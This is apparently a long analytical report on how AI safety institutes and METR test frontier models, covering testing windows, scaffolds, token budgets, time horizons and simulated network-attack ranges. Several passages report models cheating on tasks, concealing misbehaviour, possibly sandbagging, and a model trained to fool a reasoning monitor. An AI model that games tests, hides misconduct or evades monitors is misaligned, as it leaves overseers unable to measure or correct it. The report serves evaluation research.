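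The UK institute's collection included a few longer tasks. Just over half of its task families came from METR, which tested the o1 models separately. Three families took a person an hour or more:

| Task family | Time for a person | o1, pass@1 | o1, pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build a fake copy of an AI company's interface that steals access keys | 1 hour | 30% | 100% |
| Fix bugs in a training run (two versions) | 1 to 2 hours | 5% | 50% |
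| Write a fast program to remove duplicates from a dataset | 6 hours | 0% | 0% |

The three families contain only four separate tasks, and o1 made 40 attempts in total, so the results are weak evidence for or against its ability to do long pieces of AI research.

The UK institute acknowledged that its staff had not read the transcript of every attempt, even among tasks of one to four hours, and that a minor formatting error could have turned good work into a failure. This is a bigger concern because the model was known to make formatting errors. In the earlier hacking tests, the UK team had found cases where Claude 3.5 Sonnet got the answer but submitted it in the wrong form, and it counted them as correct. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* later pointed out that agentic tests depend on a lot of software, which leaves many places for bugs that don't show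 up in a pass rate.

The UK collection contained about 11,300 attempts by o1, 10,000 of them on Bugged Tools. At the hypothetical budget's 15 minutes per transcript, five people would need about eight working days to read the other 1,300. Many of these tasks were short, so the reading may take less time, but it would still take up a large part of any testing window in the table above.

The UK team also did little to adapt its agent to o1. According to US AISI and UK AISI, the team ran the development tasks for this part on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, fixed the errors that stopped tasks from working and did no further tuning to raise scores. This may help explain why the Bugged Tools result stayed so low. The report doesn't attribute the choice to a lack of time. The team may just have wanted to treat all the models alike, since tuning the agent to o1 would have made comparisons with older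 models less fair.

### Biology

The US institute tested o1 on five of the eight question sets in LAB-Bench, a public collection of multiple-choice questions about practical biology research. The five sets contain 1,166 questions on DNA and protein sequences, cloning (copying and joining pieces of DNA), laboratory protocols, figures and tables. o1 did about as well as human experts on tables and appeared weaker than them on the other four sets.

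For the sequence and cloning questions, the institute let o1 write and run Python programs with standard biology packages, because the human experts had also been given tools. The tools clearly raised o1's score on sequences but made little difference on cloning. The institute then asked o1 each cloning question 20 times and took its most frequent answer. o1 matched the experts this way, so its ordinary score had understated what a user could get from it.

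The institute did not repeat this for the sequence questions because of the cost. At 20 runs per question, the 33 cloning questions took 660 runs, but 600 sequence questions would have needed 12,000. An evaluator with a cap on its requests could also have lacked the time for that many runs.

The biology team also found time to test o1 on open-ended questions, which US AISI and UK AISI had listed as future work in the earlier report. US AISI converted 200 of the sequence questions by removing the answer options, and checked the conversions by hand. o1 generally did worse on these, which suggests that the options had been helping it. Many of its wrong answers were off by one, such as 380 where the answer key had 379.

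The US biology team extended its work between the two tests, while the UK hacking team seems to have cut back. That fits the idea that a short window does less harm to question sets. But the two teams belonged to different institutes, and a team can convert questions before it has access to the model.

Biology questions that involved tools needed the same sort of repair as the agentic tests. The US institute describes several trial runs in which staff read the logs by hand, found common errors, such as special characters that the model had not escaped correctly in its commands, and adjusted the setup. The same description appears in the earlier report, so some of this work was probably done before o1 arrived. But the institute had added new packages since that report, and o1 had its own problems using tools. The institute reports no such work for the three question sets without tools.

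### What each team said about its limits

| Domain and institute | Main limits the team named | Lack of time named? |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking, UK | No estimate of o1's ceiling; one agent design; few hard tasks; some skills untested | Yes |
| Hacking, US | Narrow range of tasks; rough comparison with people; limits on messages and attempts not chosen systematically | No |
| AI development, UK | Not all transcripts read; rough estimates of how long tasks take people; some tasks public, so models may have seen the answers | No |
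| AI development, US | Narrow, self-contained tasks; loosely controlled comparison with people | No |
| Biology, US | Multiple-choice scores say little about laboratory work; unclear link to real risk; basic tools | No |
| Biology, UK | Not published | – |

Only one of the five published parts mentions time, so there is little direct evidence. But the report's introduction says that a longer period, more resources and more agent designs would give clearer conclusions, and the summary page calls the findings preliminary for similar reasons. Both statements apply equally to biology and hacking.

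The US team's main concern about the biology tests was that multiple-choice questions can't show whether a model would help someone succeed in a laboratory. It suggested uplift studies instead. Another month of asking o1 the same questions would not have settled the matter, whereas another month with the same hacking tasks could have given the UK team time to try other agent designs and find out where o1 got stuck.

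AI development falls somewhere between the two. Neither team blamed the testing window, but with more days, staff could have read more of the transcripts and worked on tuning the agent to o1. A larger staff could have done the same without extra days, and the report gives no staffing figures for any domain.

The missing UK biology results seriously limit the comparison. Only the UK's AISI complained about the time it had for hacking tests, and its biologists may have made the same complaint in their unpublished findings. AISI already had a biology test by then. It later described a private question set on which people with biology doctorates average 40–50%, and reported that a model first beat them in 2024. It did not publish the o1 team's account of what the team could and couldn't do.

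Different teams also wrote the different parts, and some may have been more candid than others. The US hacking team had the same model during the same access period and did not mention running out of time. It used an existing public benchmark and may have had a narrower goal than the UK team, which was explicitly concerned with the upper limit of o1's abilities. Testing only whether a new model beats older ones can take less time.

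The format of the test explains the differences better than its subject does. The parts that needed repairs were those in which o1 used tools, including the biology questions on sequences and cloning. The US biology team noted that better tools might have raised o1's scores, and the hacking teams faced the same kind of limit. Biology was less affected largely because the US institute tested it with questions. If the institute had asked o1 to carry out long biology tasks on a computer, it would probably have had much the same trouble.

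### A later test in several domains

No later public report seems to repeat this design. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers hacking, chemistry and biology, but it combines results from more than 30 systems over two years rather than reporting on a single testing window. Since the o1 test, the single-model capability reports listed on AISI's blog have covered only hacking.

The nearest equivalent is the outside testing of GPT-5.5 before its release in April 2026. According to OpenAI, CAISI tested the model in both biology and hacking, and for each it had a checkpoint close to the launch version and another that refused less. Because a single institute tested both domains, this comparison avoids one weakness of the o1 comparison. In biology, CAISI found no broad increase in dangerous ability over a version of GPT-5 that did not refuse. In hacking, it found that GPT-5.5 outperformed earlier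 GPT models on two sets of tests, and its experts saw a marginal gain over GPT-5.3-Codex in manual testing. OpenAI mentions no shortage of time in either domain, but its summary covers each only briefly, and a developer has little reason to pass on such a complaint.

The other outside testers' results differed by test format. SecureBio got clear results from its biology question sets, but its results on agentic biology tasks were "less conclusive". On one of the two agentic tests, the problem was that the model refused too often. Refusals also affected question sets. In its account of a pre-release test, SecureBio noted that two of the comparison models had refused between 35% and 90% of the questions in some sets.

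In its hacking tests of GPT-5.5, AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt on narrower tasks and 100 million on simulated networks, and the model's performance was still improving at those limits. As with o1, AISI could therefore establish the least the model could do, but not the most. This time it attributed this to the token budget. More days of testing would have helped only if AISI could also have paid for longer runs.

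The GPT-5.5 case is therefore evidence that question sets and agentic tests differ, but not that too few days of testing caused the difference. It adds nothing on AI research, because the AI self-improvement section of OpenAI's system card contains only the company's own tests.

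## METR's tests of AI research ability, from o1-preview to GPT-5.6 Sol

METR had every disclosed testing window for AI research ability, and these windows ranged from six days to about three weeks. METR's record is therefore the best place to look for what evaluators gain from extra days. But its results are hard to compare because, between 2024 and 2026, the models became far more capable, METR rebuilt its tests, and OpenAI gave METR deeper access to some models than to others.

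### What METR measures

METR tested o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini on two collections of tasks, one for autonomy (getting things done on a computer without help) and one for AI research. Since March 2025 it has mostly reported time horizons instead. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) sets out the method, which initially used 170 tasks. HCAST supplied 97 of them, covering software, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, and these take a person between one minute and about 30 hours. Another 66 take 30 seconds or less. The remaining seven, from RE-Bench, are machine learning research engineering problems that take about eight hours each.

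Skilled people attempted most of the tasks first. They made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in all, and the length of a task is usually the average time of the successful attempts. Each AI agent then tried every task about eight times, and the researchers fitted a curve to its successes and failures:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here p is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is its time horizon, and β sets how steeply p falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is 50%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of 59 minutes and reached 80% on tasks of about 15 minutes, which implies a β close to 1. With β at 1, the odds of success are h divided by t, so the model had about a one in three chance on a two-hour task and one in five on a four-hour task.

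To estimate h well, METR needs many tasks of about that length, including some that the model solves and some that it fails. If the model solves nearly every task, METR has little data to locate the point where the curve crosses 50%.

### How far software tasks stand in for AI research

The RE-Bench tasks come closest to AI research. In one, the agent has to make a training script run faster without changing what it does. In another, it has to use small experiments to predict the best settings for a much larger training run. Researchers at AI companies do this sort of work, but they also choose which questions are worth an experiment, and that choice is hard to score automatically.

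Kwa and colleagues looked for ways in which their tasks are tidier than real work. A program scores every task, no task involves cooperating with other people or agents, and a single mistake rarely has serious consequences. They rated the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 features that make work messier. The average score was 3.2 and no task scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Agents did worse on messier tasks than task length predicted, by about 8% for each extra point. But they improved about as fast on messier tasks as on tidier ones, so messiness affects their level of performance more clearly than their rate of improvement.

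How long a task takes also depends on how well the person doing it knows the project. Kwa and colleagues gave agents a few real jobs from one of METR's software projects. METR's engineers, who knew the code, finished such jobs 5 to 18 times faster than outside contractors did, and the agents' results fitted the contractors' times better. One job took an engineer five minutes and a contractor an hour and a half, and the agents failed it in all 30 attempts. If those ratios held generally, a time horizon of one hour would correspond to 3 to 12 minutes of work for someone who knew the code, but a handful of jobs is thin evidence for that.

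Code can also pass tests without being acceptable. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an agent whose code often passed all the test cases on real software tasks but very rarely passed a manual review.

METR has also tried to measure directly how much AI speeds people up. In early 2025, experienced developers took 19% longer on their tasks when they could use AI tools, although they believed the tools were making them faster. By February 2026, METR had evidence that newer models did speed developers up, according to its *Progress Report December* (2026), but it could no longer tell by how much. Some developers had declined to take part or had held back work that they expected AI to speed up. Even a trial without these problems would be hard to fit into a testing window, since the first one needed 16 developers and 246 tasks, according to METR's *Progress Report September-November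 2025* (2025).

A time horizon on software tasks probably overstates how much AI research a model could take over. Poor elicitation understates what the model can do on the tasks themselves, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

A model that can't finish tidy, self-contained eight-hour tasks is very unlikely to be able to run a research programme by itself, provided that its failures reflect a real lack of ability, but finishing the tasks doesn't show that it can. METR's method therefore gives the firmest answers about models that still fail a good part of the suite.

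### o1-preview and o1

METR had access to o1-preview for six days in September 2024. It had received o1-mini six days before o1-preview, so it may already have known something about how the new models behaved. METR found that neither model exceeded the best public model it had already tested, but said it "could not confidently upper-bound their capabilities".

METR gave three reasons for its caution. The models showed strong reasoning and planning in the transcripts. A little work on the scaffold had raised their scores substantially. Many of the remaining failures also looked fixable.

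An evaluator can reasonably infer an upper bound on a model's ability when repeated repairs have stopped raising its score. With o1-preview, METR seems to have run out of time while repairs were still raising the score. A METR researcher later recalled in an online discussion that just a few days of human effort had brought substantial gains. The researcher added that other people kept improving o1-preview's coding after its release, with scaffolds such as AIDE. The final score from METR's six days of testing was therefore not the model's limit.

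For o1, later in 2024, METR tested an early checkpoint. Both o1 models "seemed to struggle with tool use" and with responding to feedback, according to Kwa and colleagues, which fits the trouble that the US and UK institutes had with their own early version of o1. METR's basic scaffold asks the model for one command at a time and runs it. For o1, METR built a more elaborate one called Triframe, which works like this at each step:

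1. The model writes a plan.
2. It proposes three commands that follow the plan and three that ignore it, so that a bad plan doesn't spoil every option.
3. It rates each of the six commands twice, on a scale from −2 to 2.
4. The scaffold runs the command with the highest average rating.

Kwa and colleagues estimate the effort on o1 at around two to three engineer-weeks, about the same as for the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet and more than for any other model in the paper. Three engineers could in principle do that work within a week if the waits between test runs were short enough. The paper reports a time horizon of 39 minutes for o1 with Triframe but no matching figure for the basic scaffold, so the effect of that work on the time horizon is unknown.

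Many of o1's failures may still have been avoidable. A commentary on METR's o1 test put the share of spurious failures at 70%. In reply, a METR researcher didn't dispute the figure but said that METR defines "spurious" broadly and that not all such failures are easy to fix. In experiments with earlier models, about half of the issues METR classed as spurious could be fixed with little effort.

Suppose an agent solves 40 of 100 tasks, and 70% of its 60 failures, or 42, are spurious. If small repairs rescue half of those, the score rises to 61. This calculation is generous, because a repaired run can still fail for a real reason and the researcher was estimating the share of issues, not of failed runs. Even half that gain would matter in judging whether a model was below a threshold.

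Kwa and colleagues also sorted 32 of o1's failed runs by cause. In 16 of them, the agent gave up early and submitted either nonsense or an answer it hadn't checked. An unchecked answer can be a spurious failure, so some of these 16 probably came from habits that more elicitation could have changed. Kwa and colleagues offer a different explanation, that the tasks o1 failed were harder than the ones older models failed.

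The o1 models may also have been in a range where small improvements raise the time horizon a lot. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are nearly equally hard for AI. Going from a time horizon of three minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. In Kwa and colleagues' figures, GPT-4o had a time horizon of nine minutes and the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet had one of 29 minutes. If Fithian is right, better scaffolds could have raised the estimates for models of that generation a lot, and the same amount of tuning should have a smaller effect on models with time horizons already well past half an hour.

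### o3 and GPT-5

METR had access to o3 for about three weeks in spring 2025. It estimated the model's time horizon at about an hour and a half, but it used only simple scaffolds and expected more elicitation to raise scores. Part of the work was running o3 and o4-mini on both the updated HCAST tasks and the older version behind METR's published trend, to keep the results comparable.

Setting the token budget also took judgement. METR apparently allowed o3 up to 16 million tokens per attempt on the HCAST tasks, eight times as many as it allowed Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A METR researcher said the older limit of two million had been high enough when METR chose it, because agents stopped making progress well before they reached it, but that it might be out of date.

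GPT-5 followed in the summer, and METR again had about three weeks to test it. METR estimated its time horizon at around 2 hours and 17 minutes. This time METR also used AI to review the reasoning the model wrote out before acting, and concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to be "strategically underperforming", or doing badly on purpose.

Extra testing days help little when a model deliberately underperforms, because it can fail the hundredth attempt as easily as the first, and its failures may look just like real ones. But if it plans the failure in its reasoning, a reader may catch it within minutes. In separate experiments in 2025, METR gave models questions that they could answer only by using a clue. When a model had to reason to use the clue, an automated monitor could almost always tell from the reasoning that it had done so.

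But an evaluator can trust a model's reasoning only if the developer hasn't trained the model to make that reasoning look innocent. METR reported that a small model trained directly against a monitor built on GPT-4o could learn to fool it. An outside tester can't easily tell whether a developer has done something similar. For GPT-5, METR gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist" of questions. The answers, though they came from OpenAI itself, made METR more confident that neither the measured abilities nor the monitoring results were misleading.

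METR called the GPT-5 evaluation "a big step forward", and its conclusions were firmer than those about o1-preview. The longer window probably helped. But METR had about as long with o3, so the number of days can't explain the progress between o3 and GPT-5. METR singled out the review of reasoning and the checklist as advances. It expected that extending the approach to stronger models would take considerable work.

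### A suite without enough hard tasks

In a discussion of the o3 results in spring 2025, a METR researcher calculated that if time horizons kept doubling every three and a half months, they would grow from an hour and a half to 16 hours in about a year. METR would then be unable to measure them with the existing HCAST tasks.

That turned out to be almost exactly right. By November 2025, METR was building longer tasks, because most of its original ones took people eight hours or less and the best models could already complete many of them. It moved to a larger suite in January 2026 and within weeks described that suite as "nearly saturated", meaning the strongest models were close to solving all of it.

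METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026, within a limited time window according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. METR estimated the model's time horizon at 16 hours or more, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. On 8 May it added the model to its public chart, along with the warning about measurements above 16 hours.

More days in March would probably have done little to narrow that interval. Running each task 20 times instead of six would have reduced the effect of luck, but METR would still have had few tasks long enough to distinguish a model with a time horizon of 10 hours from one with 50. Better elicitation might have raised the score, but mostly into a range that METR couldn't measure.

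METR can't make such tasks during a testing window, because people have to attempt them first. It has to prepare them between releases, while the models keep improving. If METR wanted three successful attempts at each of 30 tasks that take 40 hours, people would have to work 3,600 hours, more than for the entire original study. Failed attempts would add to that total, since Kwa and colleagues report that people often failed more than half the time on the longer tasks. They also say that success on realistic, difficult tasks can be too complex for a program to judge, so a person would have to grade each attempt.

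### GPT-5.6 Sol and the scoring of cheating

By the time METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, models were also cheating more. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected rate of any public model METR had tested on the same kind of scaffold. The estimate of its time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR treats the runs in which it cheated:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
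|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours | not given |

Each treatment has a problem. The standard method assumes that the model couldn't have solved the task honestly, though for some tasks it probably could have. Counting the runs as successes assumes that it always could have. Leaving them out left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, which is why the upper end of the interval is 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

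The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, a gap of about four and a half doublings. At the rate METR reported in November 2026, models need about 16 months to improve that much. The software framework is a smaller problem here, since METR's change of framework in January 2026 moved o3's time horizon by about a fifth.

Extra days of testing might have helped somewhat. METR believes that the prompts in the scaffold and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats, so it could have reworded the instructions, closed the loopholes it had found and rerun those tasks. If the model had then failed them without cheating, METR would have had good reason to trust the estimate of about 11 hours. If the model had solved them, the estimate would have risen past 16 hours, where the suite is unreliable, and METR would have needed harder tasks to produce a dependable figure.

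METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol fell short of OpenAI's Critical threshold. It based this on other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI abilities, which suggested the model was not far ahead of others.

This inference is reasonable but weaker than a measurement. Predicting the next model's strength from the trend assumes that progress continues as before, but a test before release is supposed to catch a model that departs from the trend. METR relied partly on scores supplied by the company whose model it was assessing as evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol didn't.

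OpenAI gave METR unusually deep access. It supplied the raw reasoning and the "railfree" version (presumably one without the usual restrictions), answered questions about its practices, and told METR about incidents inside the company. METR learned that the model had sometimes concealed its misbehaviour, and was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had noticed. It also warned that if a future model seemed to misbehave much less, that might be because it had learned to avoid detection. METR considers this impossible to check in a traditional pre-release test, because an evaluator would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

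METR had much better access to GPT-5.6 Sol than most outside testers get, and it still had no robust estimate of the model's time horizon. The access helped METR see that the model was cheating and how the developer had responded, but not how well the model would have done on long tasks without cheating.

### The longer tasks of November 2026

In November 2026 METR published results from a new set of harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) found that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers, and that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The original paper had found them doubling about every seven months since 2019, with signs of faster growth from 2024.

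The new suite lets METR measure the strongest public models again, at least for a while. At the new rate, a model with a time horizon of 27 hours would have a successor with one of 54 hours in less than four months, and time horizons would grow about tenfold in a year. METR took about a year to go from announcing that it was building longer tasks to publishing these results, although it released the intermediate suite in between.

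METR also added tasks that depend more on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying a story in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results support the earlier suspicion that software tasks overstate research ability. Training by trial and error works best where a program can check the answer, so models have improved fastest at the tasks that are easiest to put in a test suite. But Kinniment and colleagues found that models were also improving at hard-to-score tasks.

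Tasks like these also take longer to mark. Someone at METR had to read each proposed evaluation and decide whether it was any good, and that can't be automated while models are bad at judging such work. As METR moves from software tasks towards ones more like research, each day of a testing window will probably produce fewer results.

Some of the uncertainty in a model's time horizon comes from the times METR recorded for people doing the tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, examined how much the results depend on those times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but time horizons for single models varied much more. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

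The trend also held steady when METR changed its task suite in January 2026. METR compared the old trend with one that used new estimates where available, and both had a doubling time of 196 days. But a release decision depends on the estimate for a single model, which is less stable than the trend. Even a year of access to the model would not reduce this uncertainty, because it comes from how long people took to do the tasks.

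### Days, access and tasks

METR's record shows at least five separate problems, and extra days of testing would help with only some of them. The ratings in this table are judgements based on the cases above, because METR has not tested the remedies against each other.

| Problem | Clearest case | More days | Deeper access | Better tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixable failures remain | o1-preview, o1 | Helps most | Helps if the developer explains how to run the model | Little help |
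| The model may be underperforming on purpose | GPT-5 | Little help | Helps most | Little help |
| Cheating distorts the score | GPT-5.6 Sol | Some help, for repairs and reruns | Helps to find the cheating | Helps most |
| The tasks are too easy | Claude Mythos Preview | No help | Little help | Helps most |
| Software tasks differ from research | All of them | No help | Helps if the evaluator can study the company's own research | Helps |

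Longer testing windows are most justified when a new kind of model fails for unfamiliar reasons. The o1 models were OpenAI's first to reason at length before answering, and they worked poorly with METR's standard scaffold. By 2025 the latest models generally used METR's tools without trouble, according to Kwa and colleagues, so this source of spurious failures had shrunk. It could return with the next change in how models work, and an evaluator that had planned for a routine model would then need extra time at short notice.

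Deeper access can save evaluators days and let them answer different questions. The Codex setup guide for GPT-5.6 Sol presumably spared METR some of the trial and error it went through with o1-preview. The METR researcher who discussed the o1 test said that once a model is public, far more people will work on it than an evaluator can employ, and for far longer. To get a reasonable upper bound on the model's abilities before release, an evaluator therefore needs some advantage over those users, such as a version that doesn't refuse or permission to train the model a little further. The researcher thought evaluators rarely got a substantial advantage of this kind.

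METR's October 2026 assessment of how much AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic went furthest in examining the research itself, which software tasks measure only indirectly. Newsroom America gives the main finding as a possible doubling of the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. METR reports that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were significantly uncertain about how to combine it.

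The public can check less of an evaluation when the evaluator has deeper access. Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public, and said its redactions protected information that could help other AI developers. METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. It could also share its highest-level conclusions about risk.

The formal terms for GPT-5.6 Sol were stricter. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its report. METR understood this review as a check for confidential material and says it did not change any of its conclusions as a result. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR asked readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

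## The UK AI Security Institute's simulated company networks

The nearest hacking equivalent to METR's longest tasks is a cyber range, a simulated computer network that an AI agent attacks on its own over many steps. AISI has built several, and its 2026 results show how much a score rises when testers let the same model work longer, and how much it rises when a newer model takes the same test.

### How a range works

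Many hacking tests are capture-the-flag challenges like the ones the US institute gave o1, and each covers a single skill. In a range, the agent has to work across a whole network to reach a goal, such as finding a protected piece of data. It has to plan, use what it learned at one stage in the next, and recover when something fails.

AISI's cyber range The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a small company's network, from reconnaissance to full takeover. A human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. AISI counts how many attempts complete all 32 steps and averages the number of steps completed. The average is more useful while no model can finish, because it distinguishes an agent that gets halfway from one that makes no progress.

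As in other agentic tests, the steps have to happen one after another, so a single attempt can take many hours. On Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range, GPT-6 Astra's median successful attempt took 42.6 hours and GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4, as Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

A single attempt of 42.6 hours takes up more than half of a three-day window, even if it runs overnight. If the testers then find a broken tool and start again, the two attempts take about 85 hours, longer than the whole window. Testers also need to run attempts in parallel, because twelve attempts of 15.4 hours would take nearly eight days one after another.

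### What larger token budgets revealed

The most direct evidence that stopping an agent early hides ability comes from work that AISI and Irregular published in March 2026. For AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, each ran models from November 2025 or earlier on some of its private hacking tasks for far longer than usual. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. No model could fit 50 million tokens in its context window, so AISI gave the models a tool that compressed the earlier history as they worked.

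The testers then counted how many attempts had succeeded within each token limit. An attempt that succeeds after 30 million tokens counts as a failure under a limit of 10 million and a success under a limit of 50 million. This keeps the model, tasks and scaffold the same across limits. An agent told that it had a low limit might have worked differently, which this method can't capture. On about 8% of AISI's tasks, the models succeeded only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

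Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points:

s(T) = s(T₀) + b × log₂(T / T₀)

Here s(T) is the success rate with a budget of T tokens, T₀ is the starting budget and b is the gain per doubling. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings, so b is about 5.4 points. Doubling the budget again to 100 million tokens would add another 5.4 points, as would doubling it from there to 200 million. The success rate can't rise past 100%, but the newer models were still gaining at the highest budgets, while older models gained less.

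AISI later measured the effect as a time horizon, using the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time instead of half the time. For the strongest models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the time horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. The higher figure is partly an extrapolation, because the longest task in the suite takes an expert 12 hours, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. This sevenfold increase from the larger budget alone equals nearly three doublings of the time horizon, which would take more than a year of new models at the pace AISI estimated in February 2026.

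Small token budgets understate a model's abilities most on long tasks. In hacking and software work, the number of tokens an agent needs is roughly proportional to the time a person needs raised to a power between 0.7 and 1, so a task that takes a person twice as long requires about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. AISI estimates that an hour-long task takes millions of tokens and a week-long one takes billions. No model finished The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens.

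The range results rest on few attempts, and AISI did not give every model the same number:

| Models tested on The Last Ones | Attempts with up to 10 million tokens | Attempts with up to 100 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 | 10 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 Codex | 15 | 5 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 10 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o | 10 | none |

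With up to 100 million tokens, Claude Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps and Opus 4.6 completed 16. Scores had not levelled off, and AISI expected Mythos Preview to do better with more tokens. These figures are therefore a minimum, even though the token limit was 40 times the one AISI uses to track its long-term trend.

AISI keeps the low 2.5-million-token limit so that it can compare new models with old ones. Without the limit, the strongest models succeed so often on the narrower tasks that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. Even with it, Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt. A larger budget can reveal more ability only if the test includes tasks the model still fails.

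Larger token budgets don't help in every subject. On HealthBench, a set of healthcare tests, every model levelled off within its usual budget. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program, and help little when feedback is weak or missing. This fits the idea that tight limits lower scores more on agentic tests than on question sets. But larger budgets can also help on question sets, at least when models have room to reason at length. AISI found a gain of about 22% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard academic questions, when it raised the budget from 1 million to 5 million tokens.

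A token budget is also different from a testing window. At the limit of 50 million tokens, the average attempt in the March study cost about $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60. At that average, five attempts at each of the 78 hacking tasks in AISI's later analysis would cost about $4,000. A team with three days could probably afford these attempts and finish them in time if the developer's servers could handle enough of them at once. If a team with three months stopped every attempt at 2.5 million tokens, it would still miss the successes that come later.

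A short window does harm when testers lower the token limit to fit everything in, or don't have time to learn that their usual limit is too low for a new model. Irregular proposes choosing the limit by cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost is high when the limit is so low that almost nothing succeeds. It falls as the limit rises, then climbs again once the extra tokens only prolong attempts that will fail. To find the lowest point, testers need to run some long attempts with the new model, which takes up part of the window. AISI has released a tool that stops a test once the estimate is precise or stable enough (*Updates on AISI's work*), which should save some of that time.

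### The results from April to December 2026

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April, was the first model to complete The Last Ones, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It could not complete Cooling Tower, AISI's other range at the time, which focuses on the technology that runs industrial equipment. It got stuck in that range's ordinary computer systems, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment. AISI also warned that its ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

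GPT-5.5 then completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts. In May, AISI reported that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. Within about five weeks of the first full completion, models had completed each of AISI's ranges at least once.

AISI built Zero Energy with the security firm SpecterOps to last longer, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The range imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research and follows many standard defensive practices. AISI deliberately left a weak route for models to find in The Last Ones, but Zero Energy has no such route, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, and models solved it the first time AISI used it.

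| Model | Range | When AISI tested it | Full completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | The Last Ones | before release | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | around its release in April | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | The Last Ones | by May, after the first test | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | Cooling Tower | by May, after the first test | 3 of 10 |
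| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | after its release in July | none |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | probably after its release in September | 11 of 11 that finished |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 10 to 13 November, before release | 12 of 12 |

The timing of the GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra tests is an inference. AISI began its harder ranges after the April result and spent five months on Zero Energy, so the range is unlikely to have been ready before September. GPT-5.6 Sol was already public by then. OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, according to the Indian newspaper Mathrubhumi, when AISI had paused its riskiest hacking tests. If AISI ran Zero Energy after the launch, the result came too late to inform OpenAI's decision to release GPT-6 Astra or the "Critical" cyber rating it gave the model.

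The dates are firmer for GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI tested a pre-release version from 10 to 13 November, and OpenAI published its system card on 17 November. Of the hacking tests, this one comes closest to having a published window, although AISI may have had the model for longer than the four days of testing.

GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful attempt cost $168, and GPT-6 Astra's cost $429. At $168 each, GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve attempts would have cost about $2,000. The conditions favoured the models. AISI tested them with their cyber safeguards off, and the network had automated security controls but nobody watching it or responding. A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no login details, but AISI considers that they effectively started with a foothold in the network, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?*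 (2026) explains. In the next version, AISI will separately test starting outside the network and starting with a foothold.

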